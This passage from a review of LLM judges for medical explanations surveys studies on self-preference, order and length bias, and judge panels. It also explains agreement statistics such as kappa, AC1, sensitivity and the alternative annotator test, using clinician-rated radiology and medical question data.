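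Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, raise a different objection to such findings, using general text tasks. A judge that prefers its own wrong answer to a better one may be unable to tell which is right. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B favoured its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time and other models' wrong answers almost as often. Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own 62.0% of the time and others' about 43%, which left about 19 percentage points of real self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, only about a tenth of the measured self-preference remained after this check.

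Labels can themselves bias judges. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that self-preference disappeared in blind judging once they controlled for quality and severity. But judges gave higher scores to material labelled as their own and lower scores to material labelled as another's, regardless of its actual source. Labelling a response "your answer" may therefore be riskier than labelling it with a model's name.

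### Self-preference in vision-language judges

The largest test with images comes from *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026). Twelve vision-language models each captioned 4,500 everyday photographs in one sentence. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human-written references and once without, which gave 1,296,000 scores.

The researchers first put every judge's average scores on a common scale, which removes differences in severity. They then compared the twelve judges' scores for each author, which removes differences in caption quality. Every model rated its own captions more favourably than the average judge did, with and without references.

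References did not reliably reduce self-preference. They lowered GPT-4o's from 1.08 to 0.55 but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1.84 to 2.64. These figures measure how far a judge stands out from the other eleven, not how many points it adds. With twelve judges, the highest possible value is a little over 3. InternVL2.5-8B reached 3.02, but a judge could reach that value even if all the differences in score were small.

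In one apparent case of self-preference, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption, which mistook pieces of wood for beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most judges scored the caption below their usual average. A medical judge that shared its candidate's misreading might likewise accept the shifted windpipe. No one seems to have published a comparable experiment on medical explanations, which are longer than captions and leave more room for a recognisable style.

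Related models also tended to favour one another. Among four models built on Qwen, nine of the twelve ratings they gave one another's captions were higher than average. The text-only results from Ansari and colleagues suggest the same tendency, although their measure of favouritism within model families includes each model's ratings of itself.

### What length alone can explain

In the study by Ansari and colleagues, doubling an answer's length was associated with an improvement of 1.31 places in rank. In simulated doctor-patient conversations, the improvement was up to three places. This is weak evidence of length bias, because a longer answer may also contain more useful medical information.

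Separating the two requires an experiment that changes the wording, like the padding test in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*. A stricter test pairs long answers with the wrong questions. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which some clinical judges still gave such answers high scores.

### An audit of three judging formats

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, looked for several of these faults in real hospital documents. The audit is text-only and in German. It uses four collections from one university hospital, with ratings by clinicians:

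| Format | Texts | What clinicians did | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a scale | 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports; 97 nursing summaries | Gave 6,685 ratings, mostly from 1 to 5 | Judges' errors on report summaries exceeded the clinicians' own disagreement |
| Choice between two | 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one human-written and one by Qwen3-235B | Compared each pair on five criteria | Judges reversed 17–34% of verdicts when the order changed |
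| Pass or fail | 710 sections of letters explaining cancer care to patients | Flagged errors and graded their severity | Judges caught between 13% and 90% of serious errors |

Six open models, including the medical model MedGemma-27B, served as judges. Each judged everything three times under each of three prompts: the clinicians' criteria alone, those criteria with the detailed rules used to train the clinicians, and those criteria with example judgments. A fourth set-up took the majority vote of three judges.

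Detailed rules increased every model's scoring error, although they should in theory make scoring more consistent. Examples improved all six models' choices between summaries. But no prompt improved all three formats (scores, choices between summaries and pass-or-fail checks) for any model, so a prompt that works for scores needs separate testing before use in pass-or-fail checks.

MedGemma-27B was the most sensitive to order. It agreed with the clinicians 54% of the time when the human-written summary came first and 30% when it came second. When a judge reverses its verdict after the summaries are swapped, it has chosen each summary once, so the reversal shows only an effect of order. Pakull and colleagues, however, interpret the direction of such reversals as a preference for model-written text.

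MedGemma's average of 42% over both orders is better evidence for their conclusion. The clinicians nearly always preferred the human-written summary, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. MedGemma had not written the competing summaries, so its preference for model-written text is not strictly self-preference. Self-preference may still have affected Qwen3-235B, which was judging its own summaries.

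Severity varied by criterion. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, chosen as the judge whose scores were closest to the clinicians', overrated the report summaries' brevity by 1.31 points and their accuracy by 0.66, but underrated their thoroughness by 0.48. It also overrated their usefulness but underrated that of the nursing summaries. Subtracting a fixed amount from all its scores would therefore make some of them worse.

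The same judge was also among the less stable. With examples in the prompt, its scores for the same text typically varied by 0.36 points between runs. A Qwen model varied by about 0.03 under the plain prompt, but its scores were no closer to the clinicians'. Consistent scores don't show that a judge is accurate, because it can repeat the same mistake in every run.

The researchers estimated that if the best judge in each format replaced the clinicians, 57.2% of the rating categories and 41.7% of the winners would change, and 10.2% of the serious errors would be missed. The judge with this low miss rate also raised many false alarms.

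Pakull and colleagues recommend against using these judges without supervision. They say the judges could help compare versions of a system, if developers report the known biases, and select texts for clinicians to review. They also recommend reporting results separately for cases where clinicians agreed and where they disagreed, because the judges' scores differed most from the clinicians' when the clinicians were unanimous. Each format used different texts, so the audit does not show whether choosing between two texts is harder for judges in general or only for these discharge summaries. The researchers also did not test the strongest commercial models.

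### Agreement, bias and abstention in MedQADE

A second German study, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), tested whether judges indicate uncertainty. Its text-only test, MedQADE, consists of 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from flashcards for medical students. Five models each filled every gap with a word or short term, giving 19,000 answers.

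Physicians marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. All ten physicians marked the answers to 200 questions. For the other questions, two physicians marked each set of answers, and the tenth physician joined when they disagreed. Nine models then judged the same answers by the same criteria, with the flashcard's answer supplied as guidance.

Pairs of physicians agreed with an average kappa of 0.61. Agreement between one physician and the consensus of the other nine was 0.71, which is a fairer comparison for the judges. Against the consensus of all ten physicians, Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.69, GPT-5.4 Mini 0.62, and Gemma 3 4B, the weakest judge, 0.33.

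To measure bias, the researchers compared each judge's verdicts on an answer with those of judges from other model families. Four of the five models that had also written answers accepted more of their own than the outside judges did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, accepted 4 points fewer. Judges also favoured answers from related models in five of six comparisons, by 4 to 12 points.

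These gaps could partly reflect how strict or lenient each judge is overall. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of its own model's answers and outside judges accept 50% of them. If the judge's acceptance rate for other models' answers is also 10 percentage points higher than the outside judges' rate, it is lenient and has no self-preference. The physicians had already marked the same answers, so a developer could separate leniency from self-preference by checking whether a judge wrongly accepts its own model's answers more often than other models' answers.

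Physicians and models differed most clearly in when they abstained. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges closest to the physicians, never abstained in 19,000 verdicts. The two weakest judges abstained most often, but not consistently more on harder questions. Developers therefore can't rely on a judge to send doubtful cases to a clinician, even when the prompt offers that option.

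### The strictest judge is not always the most accurate

A severe judge can appear to have high standards. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues tested this in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a study of medical image questions. Three judges decided whether 500 answers meant the same as the correct ones. They saw the question and both answers, but not the image. A human expert decided the 55 cases on which the judges disagreed, as well as 70 on which they all agreed.

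| Judge | Accepted answers that the expert also accepted | Acceptable answers that the judge accepted | Disputes in which the expert agreed with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.6% | 55.8% | 20 of 55 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.6% | 75.3% | 31 of 55 |
| Qwen3-30B | 86.0% | 96.1% | 41 of 55 |

GPT-5 was the strictest judge. It almost never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected nearly half of the acceptable ones. For example, it rejected "no disease" when the correct answer was "none". It was the only judge to reject an answer in 27 disputes, and the expert disagreed with it in 23. The percentages overstate how often the judges would fail in ordinary use, because the sample contains every dispute but only some of the easy cases.

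Byun and colleagues used Qwen3-4B for the study itself because it is cheap to run and knows a lot of medicine for its size. They also argue that accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, though by that standard GPT-5 was the better judge. The argument is reasonable when the concern is a model's accuracy, but it would be a poor one if a strict judge rejected "no signs of tension" as a way of saying that the windpipe is central and the developer then trained the model to stop using the phrase.

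### What the usual remedies can fix

Developers often combine several remedies, but each works only on certain faults:

| Remedy | What it can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Judging both orders | Most of the order effect | Self-preference, length bias, severity |
| A judge from another family | Its preference for its own and related models | Order effects, length bias, severity |
| A panel of judges | Part of each judge's individual bias and random error | Any bias that the judges share |
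| Repeated runs | Random error | Every bias, though shuffling also reduces order effects |

If a judge sees a pair of explanations in both orders and picks whichever explanation is shown first each time, the developer can only record a tie and still doesn't know the right verdict. This would have happened in about a third of comparisons with MedGemma-27B in the German audit.

Using a judge from a different model family can also introduce a new preference. Koyama and colleagues found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, favoured each other's captions. A panel reduces the effect of such preferences because each judge determines only part of the score. The study's five-model panel, with weights learned from human ratings, had a self-preference score of 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. It matched human ratings about as well as GPT-4o did.

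Panels do much less for errors that all the judges make. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on text-only questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and their majority answer counted as correct. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on *r*, the average correlation between its judges' errors:

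effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × *r*)

On the main set of 1,000 questions, *r* was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, though identifying the best member requires questions with known answers. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

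Choosing one judge from each family did not help. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most alike. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar overlap when they tested three language models on 84 cases that a simpler classifier had got wrong with high confidence. The models repeated the classifier's errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected.

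Panels also added little in the medical studies. In MedQADE, the best panel of five had a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though the researchers had picked the panel using the same questions. The three-judge panel in the German audit brought no measurable gain either. A panel would probably not stop judges from accepting a plausible explanation, since most of the judges in JUPE became more lenient when they saw one.

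Before adding a second judge, a developer can run both judges on explanations that clinicians have already scored and count the errors they share. If both miss the shifted-windpipe error, the second judge adds cost and false confidence. A judge that is slightly less accurate overall but catches it may be the better addition.

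## Measuring agreement between judge and clinicians

A developer can test whether a judge catches errors like the shifted windpipe by having the judge and clinicians grade the same explanations and comparing their verdicts. The same judge can look excellent or poor depending on how the developer measures agreement.

Suppose that clinicians and a judge check 200 statements, five from each of 40 explanations, and mark each one as hallucinated or not. The numbers are invented:

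| | Clinicians: hallucinated | Clinicians: not hallucinated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: hallucinated | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Judge: not hallucinated | 12 | 178 | 190 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The judge agrees with the clinicians on 186 of the 200 statements, or 93%, but misses 12 of the 20 hallucinations.

### Choosing a measure

| Measure | What it shows | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How often both give the same verdict | Yes-or-no items, as a first look |
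| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance | Yes-or-no items and unordered labels, such as error types |
| Gwet's AC1 | Agreement beyond chance, with chance defined differently | The same, alongside sensitivity and specificity |
| Sensitivity and specificity | The share of hallucinations the judge flags, and the share of other statements it leaves unflagged | Yes-or-no items, especially when errors are rare |
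| Weighted kappa | Agreement beyond chance, with partial credit for near misses | Ordered scores from two raters |
| Intraclass correlation | How much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between explanations | Scores from two or more raters |
| Mean absolute error | The average distance between scores, in points | Scores, alongside another measure |
| Rank correlation | Whether both put things in the same order | Rankings of models |

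Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, suggest reporting two or more measures of agreement, which should lead to the same conclusion. The measures for the 200 statements lead to different conclusions.

### Kappa, AC1 and rare errors

Two raters who both say "not hallucinated" most of the time will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

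kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the clinicians would agree if each flagged statements at random, at their own usual rate. The clinicians flag 10% of statements and the judge flags 5%, so they would agree by chance on 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86 of them. Kappa is therefore (0.93 − 0.86) ÷ 0.14 = 0.50.

AC1 has the same form but a different chance term:

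AC1 = (observed agreement − *g*) ÷ (1 − *g*), where *g* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the average of the two flagging rates, 0.075, which makes *g* about 0.14 and AC1 0.92. The statistician Kilem Gwet assumed that raters guess on only some items, and that a lopsided split between yes and no indicates little guessing. Vach and Gerke (2023) point out in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that *g* is also the rate at which two independent raters would disagree if both flagged items at rate *p*. As errors become rarer, chance agreement rises and chance disagreement falls, so kappa and AC1 move in opposite directions.

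Two more invented judges illustrate this. One never flags anything, and the other flags 26 of the 200 statements, including 16 of the 20 hallucinations.

| | Original judge | Judge that never flags | More alert judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0 | 0.66 |
| AC1 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Sensitivity | 40% | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity | 98.9% | 100% | 94.4% |

A study that reported only agreement or AC1 would make all three judges look good. The more alert judge has a slightly lower AC1 than the original, although it catches twice as many hallucinations. Kappa ranks the three sensibly, but a reader couldn't tell from a kappa of 0.50 whether the judge misses hallucinations or raises false alarms. Sensitivity and specificity show this directly.

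Some researchers defend AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (2013) examined pairs of clinicians diagnosing personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, the pairs agreed on 88–100% of patients, yet the lowest kappa was 0.57, while the lowest AC1 was 0.76. A low kappa could make clinicians distrust a diagnosis on which they nearly always agree. This objection to kappa is fair when the question is how often two raters agree, but it matters less when the judge's job is to find the rare statement that could hurt someone. Vach and Gerke also give an extreme case in which two raters each say yes 90% of the time and disagree as often as those rates allow. Their kappa is −0.11, but their AC1 is 0.76.

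The usual verbal labels make the confusion worse. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists the most common set, by Landis and Koch, in which 0.41–0.60 is "moderate" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". The original judge's agreement would be moderate by kappa and almost perfect by AC1. Landis and Koch devised the labels for kappa and admitted that the boundaries were arbitrary. Geijer and colleagues advise against applying them to AC1, as do Vach and Gerke.

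The AC1 values from MedRealMM should be read with the same caution. GPT-5's AC1 was higher on negative items than on positive ones, but if responses seldom triggered the negative items, even a judge that never detected a violation would have a high AC1 on them.

### Small samples and enriched samples

The original judge's sensitivity is uncertain because it was measured on only twenty hallucinations. The 95% interval runs from about 22% to 61% of hallucinations caught. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) calls for always reporting such intervals.

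A developer can narrow the interval by deliberately including more explanations with errors, but this changes the other measures. If the sample contained 100 hallucinations among 200 statements, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, agreement would fall from 93% to 69%, AC1 from 0.92 to 0.44 and kappa from 0.50 to 0.39. For the same reason, MedThinkVQA's kappas, which come from a sample in which about a fifth of the steps were false, are not directly comparable with kappas from a sample with fewer errors. Sensitivity and specificity are more comparable across samples, provided that the added errors are no easier to spot than the usual ones.

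### A real case: choosing the judge for MAM-AI

MAM-AI (Ren, 2026) is a medical question-answering assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs entirely on an Android phone. To choose a judge for its answers, Ren tested five models on 6,853 text-only decisions, already labelled by physicians, about whether a response met a HealthBench criterion. Physicians marked most criteria as met, so "not met" is the rare verdict.

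The table covers the decisions on which the physicians agreed with one another. The last column is balanced accuracy, the average of the two columns before it:

| Judge | Overall agreement | Agreement when physicians said "met" | Agreement when physicians said "not met" | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 70% |
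| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 76% |

Llama-4 Maverick had the highest overall agreement with physicians but missed more than half of the failures. Three of the five models agreed with physicians less often than a program that always outputs "met", and those three were the best at detecting failures.

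Ren chose gpt-oss-120b partly because anyone can rerun an open model and partly because the share of criteria it marked as met was closest to the physicians'. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, compared with 3.8 percentage points less for gpt-oss-120b and nearly 19 points less for GPT-5. A matching share is useful for reporting an average score, but it can also occur when wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected items cancel out. GPT-5 might be better at catching dangerous statements, since it missed 18% of failures and gpt-oss-120b missed 32%.

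### Two traps with scores

Ordered scores need measures that treat a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa does this by adding up disagreements:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Quadratic weights penalize small differences least relative to large ones, counting a gap of one point as 1, two points as 4 and three points as 9.

Intraclass correlation has several versions. Consistency versions ignore a constant difference between raters, while absolute-agreement versions count it as error. Versions also differ in whether they measure the reliability of one rater or of several raters' average. Geijer and colleagues warn that readers cannot interpret the result unless the study reports which version it used.

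Suppose two more judges score explanations from 1 to 5 for freedom from hallucination. The first judge scores 40 explanations and always gives one point more than the clinicians, who gave ten explanations each a 1, 2, 3 and 4. The second judge scores the 40 explanations that the 200 statements came from. All 20 hallucinations are in five of these explanations. Clinicians gave those five a 2 and the other 35 a 5, while the second judge gives all 40 a 5.

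| Measure | One point too high | Always gives 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 88% |
| Mean absolute error | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | Undefined |
| Intraclass correlation (consistency) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Intraclass correlation (absolute agreement) | 0.72 | 0 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.71 | 0 |

The first judge would be fine for ranking explanations, and a developer who knew about the extra point could subtract it. But if the developer accepted only explanations that this judge scored 4 or more, every explanation that clinicians had scored 3 would pass. James points out that two raters' scores can correlate perfectly and still differ systematically.

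The second judge is useless, yet it has the smaller average error because nearly all the clinicians' scores are alike. The average errors reported for DermBench, the dermatology judge, were of similar size, and they alone can't show whether its scores are informative. A study should report how spread out the clinicians' scores were, and preferably how a judge that always gave the most common score would have done.

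### Agreement on explanations and agreement on models

A developer deciding between two candidate models may not need every verdict to be right, as long as the better model gets the better total. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, work out how a judge's errors affect this comparison. If a share *x* of a model's statements are hallucinated, the judge will report:

reported share = sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*)

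The original judge would report 5.0% for a model that hallucinates in 10% of its statements and 8.9% for one that hallucinates in 20%. Both figures are far too low, but they rank the models correctly. The judge's errors shrink the gap from 10 percentage points to 3.9 because they multiply it by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.39 here. The developer needs more explanations to distinguish a smaller gap from chance. Sensitivity and specificity can also help correct the reported percentages.

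That multiplier, known as Youden's *J*, increases with balanced accuracy, so Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a judge. In one of their examples, two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 chatbot responses, of which 8.3% contained one. The first judge had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 85%, and the second 57% and 92%. The second scored higher on plain accuracy and on macro-F1, the measure used in HealthBench and ClinConsensus, but the first scored higher on balanced accuracy, by 0.81 to 0.75. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge for ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for plain accuracy. A developer might still prefer the second judge if clinicians had to review every flag, because it raised 69 false alarms to the first judge's 133.

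This assumes that the judge is equally good at spotting every model's errors. Suppose it catches 80% of the hallucinations of the model that hallucinates in 10% of its statements, but only 40% of the worse model's, perhaps because that model is related to the judge. It would then report 9.0% for the better model and 8.9% for the worse one. Checking sensitivity separately for each candidate model, rather than for all of them together, would reveal the problem.

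A high rank correlation between judge and clinicians is also weak evidence when it covers only a few models. Three models have only six possible orders, so a judge that ranked them at random would match the clinicians' order one time in six.

### Clinicians' agreement as a yardstick

A kappa of 0.50 is hard to interpret without knowing how well clinicians agree with one another on the same statements. In their scoping review of 49 healthcare studies, Li and colleagues cite MedHELM, a set of medical tests for language models. Its panel of model judges agreed with clinicians slightly better than clinicians agreed with one another, with intraclass correlations of 0.47 and 0.43.

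Agreement between clinicians is not a strict upper limit on performance, although Li and colleagues describe results like these as performance ceilings. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two annotators who followed the same underlying rule but applied it with a lot of random variation. They trained a simple model on 1,000 of the annotators' labels. On new cases, kappa was only 0.16 between the two annotators, but about 0.35 between the model and the annotators. The model agreed with them more closely because it had learned their shared rule and didn't add random variation.

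The result held when the annotators had somewhat different thresholds, but failed when they relied heavily on information that the model didn't have. A judge without the X-ray lacks such information about the rib fracture, so it could easily agree with clinicians less than they agree with each other, even if it reasoned well about everything else.

A judge's score against a majority vote should also be compared with a single clinician's score against the majority vote of the others. A majority vote removes some of the clinicians' individual errors, so any reasonable rater tends to agree better with the vote than with one clinician. The physicians in MedQADE, for instance, agreed better with their colleagues' consensus than with one another in pairs. If a typical clinician caught only half of the 20 hallucinations that colleagues had marked, the original judge's sensitivity of 40% would be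 much less alarming.

Agreement measures cannot detect an error that the judge and the clinicians both make. If they all overlook a rib fracture, they are counted as agreeing. More clinicians would help, but of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 13 had no human involvement, and the median number of expert validators in the rest was three.

### When clinicians disagree

Some disagreements between clinicians have a right answer. If one radiologist sees a rib fracture and another doesn't, a third can review the image, or a CT scan may settle the question. This adjudication suits most statements about what an image shows, and it produces a clear label to compare with the judge's answer. The study should still report how often the clinicians disagreed before adjudication, because otherwise the final labels look more certain than they were.

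Other disagreements remain after everyone has looked carefully. The advice to decompress the chest could be one of them if the patient's record is incomplete. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects to treating such variation as noise, which assumes that a single true label exists. A developer can preserve the variation by recording, for example, that two of five physicians accepted the advice. A judge that gave the advice a 40% chance of being acceptable would match the physicians better than one that rejected it outright. Recording the variation requires more physicians per explanation, since two physicians who disagree reveal little about how opinion divides.

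The developer can also leave the clinicians' disagreements unresolved and compare the judge with each clinician in turn, to see whether it agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this idea into a statistical test. It needs at least three people to label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. For a medical judge, the steps are:

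1. Set one clinician aside.
2. For each statement, measure how well the judge's verdict matches those of the remaining clinicians, and how well the absent clinician's does. For yes-or-no verdicts, this is the share of the others who gave the same verdict. For scores, it is based on the distance from the others' scores.
3. Calculate how often the judge matches at least as well as the absent clinician, and how often the clinician matches at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
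4. Subtract an allowance, *ε*, from the clinician's figure, because a judge is cheaper. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. Use a paired *t*-test to check whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the reduced one. If so, the judge "wins" against that clinician.
6. Repeat for every clinician, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

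Suppose three radiologists mark 100 statements. The judge matches the second and third radiologists better than the first does on 8 statements, worse on 12, and equally well on 80. Counting ties for both, the judge scores 0.88 and the first radiologist scores 0.92. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge has to beat 0.72, which it does easily. With an allowance of 0.1, it has to beat 0.82, and its lead of 0.06 could be due to chance (*p* is about 0.09).

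The allowance lets the judge "win" against a radiologist who was closer to the other annotators more often than the judge was. The suggested allowance is largest for experts because their time costs most, but repeating their mistakes may also do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues accept any allowance that a researcher can justify, including by the consequences of errors, and suggest that high-stakes fields could require the judge to win against more than half of the annotators. A medical developer has good reason to consider the consequences of errors when setting the allowance and to require the judge to win against more than half.

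One of their ten collections used medical images. Six skilled annotators had scored skin lesions for features linked to melanoma, and four models of the time scored the same images, with an allowance of 0.15:

| Model | Correlation with annotators | Share of annotators it won against |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.73 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.72 | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.70 | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0% |

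The correlations are almost the same, but two models passed and two failed. The models did well on colour but poorly on shape features such as an irregular border, so a pass on the whole collection would not justify trusting a judge on each criterion.

Rare errors cause trouble here too. Annotators gave 89% of the text summaries in one collection the top score for consistency, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that gave every summary the top score would pass, because it would tie so often. They address this by weighting each item by how rare its majority label is. In the 200-statement example, each hallucinated statement would count 10 times and each of the others 1.11 times. The two groups would then have equal influence, so a judge that never flagged anything could no longer make up for its misses with the 180 easy statements.

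Many developers have only one specialist. For them, the paper offers a variant in which less expert people, such as trainees, label the same items. The judge passes if its labels are closer to the specialist's than the trainees' labels are.

### When different clinicians mark different cases

The original test needs the same clinicians throughout, which is hard to arrange in a hospital. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor by some of the same researchers, removes this requirement. The new test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the judge's. The judge passes if agreement in these mixed panels is reliably either no lower than agreement among humans alone or only slightly lower. By default, disagreement may grow by up to a tenth. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to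 0.44, so agreement in the mixed panels must be at least 0.56.

In simulations with known right answers, this test passed more of the judges that were better than the humans than the original test did, and it wrongly passed worse judges at the same rate. It passed 88% of the better judges with 100 items and 98% with 200. On real data, a collection of everyday photographs with known labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

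Recent models judged 20 collections of text, images, audio and video, mostly on everyday subjects. They passed in 35.3% of the 201 combinations of judge and collection, or 47.3% when each judge used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 collections with at least one prompt. Every judge passed on some collections and none passed on others, so passing on one task is weak evidence that a judge will pass on another.

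A judge that passes is about as good as one more person from the same group, which means little if the group's members hardly agree with one another. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. If clinicians' agreement on a criterion is lower than that, it is better to rewrite the criterion or give them more of the patient's record than to test another judge.

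## What comparisons with clinicians have found

Most published comparisons between model judges and clinicians use simpler statistics than these tests, and in most the judge reads only text. Even in radiology, the judge may receive a written report and no image.

### Radiology answers judged from the report

In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) had three models answer simulated patients' questions about 200 radiology reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored all 12,000 answers, giving 3 if the answer was accurate and complete, 2 if it was ambiguous or incomplete, and 1 if it contained a clinically significant error. The judge received the report text but no images, so it could check whether an answer matched the report but not whether the radiologist had read the scan correctly.

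Three radiologists scored a random sample of 1,200 answers without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's scores matched each radiologist's 88.8–89.9% of the time. The three radiologists and a senior colleague then settled the disputed cases, and the judge's scores matched the final ones 90.5% of the time.

The panel read the judge's scores and reasons before deciding, so the final scores are not independent of the judge. In one case, the report listed four broken ribs and a dislocated hip, but the model told the patient there were no serious fractures. Two of the three radiologists gave this answer full marks at first, and all three changed their score to 1 after reading the judge's reasons. The judge had found a dangerous error that they had missed. But a judge's reasons could also persuade a panel to abandon a correct verdict, and the study can't show how often that happened. The effect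 on the overall figure is small, since agreement was already close to 90% before the panel met.

The bigger problem is that nearly all the answers were good:

| Judge's score | Panel gave 1 | Panel gave 2 | Panel gave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 | 0 | 16 | 88 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 1,067 |

A program that gave every answer a 3 would have agreed with the panel 97.2% of the time, more often than Gemini did. Cohen's kappa for this table is only 0.23. Gemini flagged 22 of the 34 flawed answers, but it also flagged 99 good ones, so fewer than one in five of its flags were correct.

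Shin and colleagues report a "critical miss rate" of 0.17% because, out of 1,200 answers, the judge gave full marks to two that the panel had scored 1. But the panel gave only five answers a 1, so the judge missed two of the five worst.

The false alarms also affect the study's results for the three candidate models. The judge gave less than full marks to 16.1% of GPT-4o mini's answers, 6.2% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 5.1% of Grok's. If most of its flags across the full set were also wrong, the true failure rates would be much lower.

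### Judges that see the image

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Med-RewardBench*, gave their judges images. They took questions from five collections of medical images and kept those that fewer than three of five small models could answer. Medical professionals then reviewed the questions, leaving 1,026 that covered 13 parts of the body. Each question came with two responses, chosen at random from the responses of twelve models.

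Three general practitioners, each with four or five years of experience, picked the better response on accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality. The judges received the same instructions as the doctors, with the image, the question and both responses, but no expert reference. The table shows how often some of the 32 judges made the same choice as the doctors, where guessing would give about 50%:

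| Judge | Type | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | General, commercial | 68.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | General, open | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General, open | 65.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | General, commercial | 63.5% |
| MedDr | Medical | 57.8% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | Medical | 55.6% |
| Med-Flamingo | Medical | 51.3% |

Most models agreed with the doctors only about 55% of the time on accuracy, the criterion that matters most for the pneumothorax explanations. Medical training didn't help. HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical model about the same size as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, did nine points worse, although it is a year older.

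These results are hard to interpret without knowing how well one doctor would have matched the others. As evidence of consistency, Ding and colleagues report that at least two of the three doctors agreed on every answer in a sample of 84 uncertain cases, but this is guaranteed when three doctors choose between two options. Two responses drawn at random may also be about equally good, in which case another doctor would often disagree with the majority too.

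The choice of doctors and criteria raises further doubts. General practitioners judged responses about eye disease and tissue slides, and specialists might have chosen differently. The "responsiveness" criterion includes timely feedback, which nobody can judge from two finished texts.

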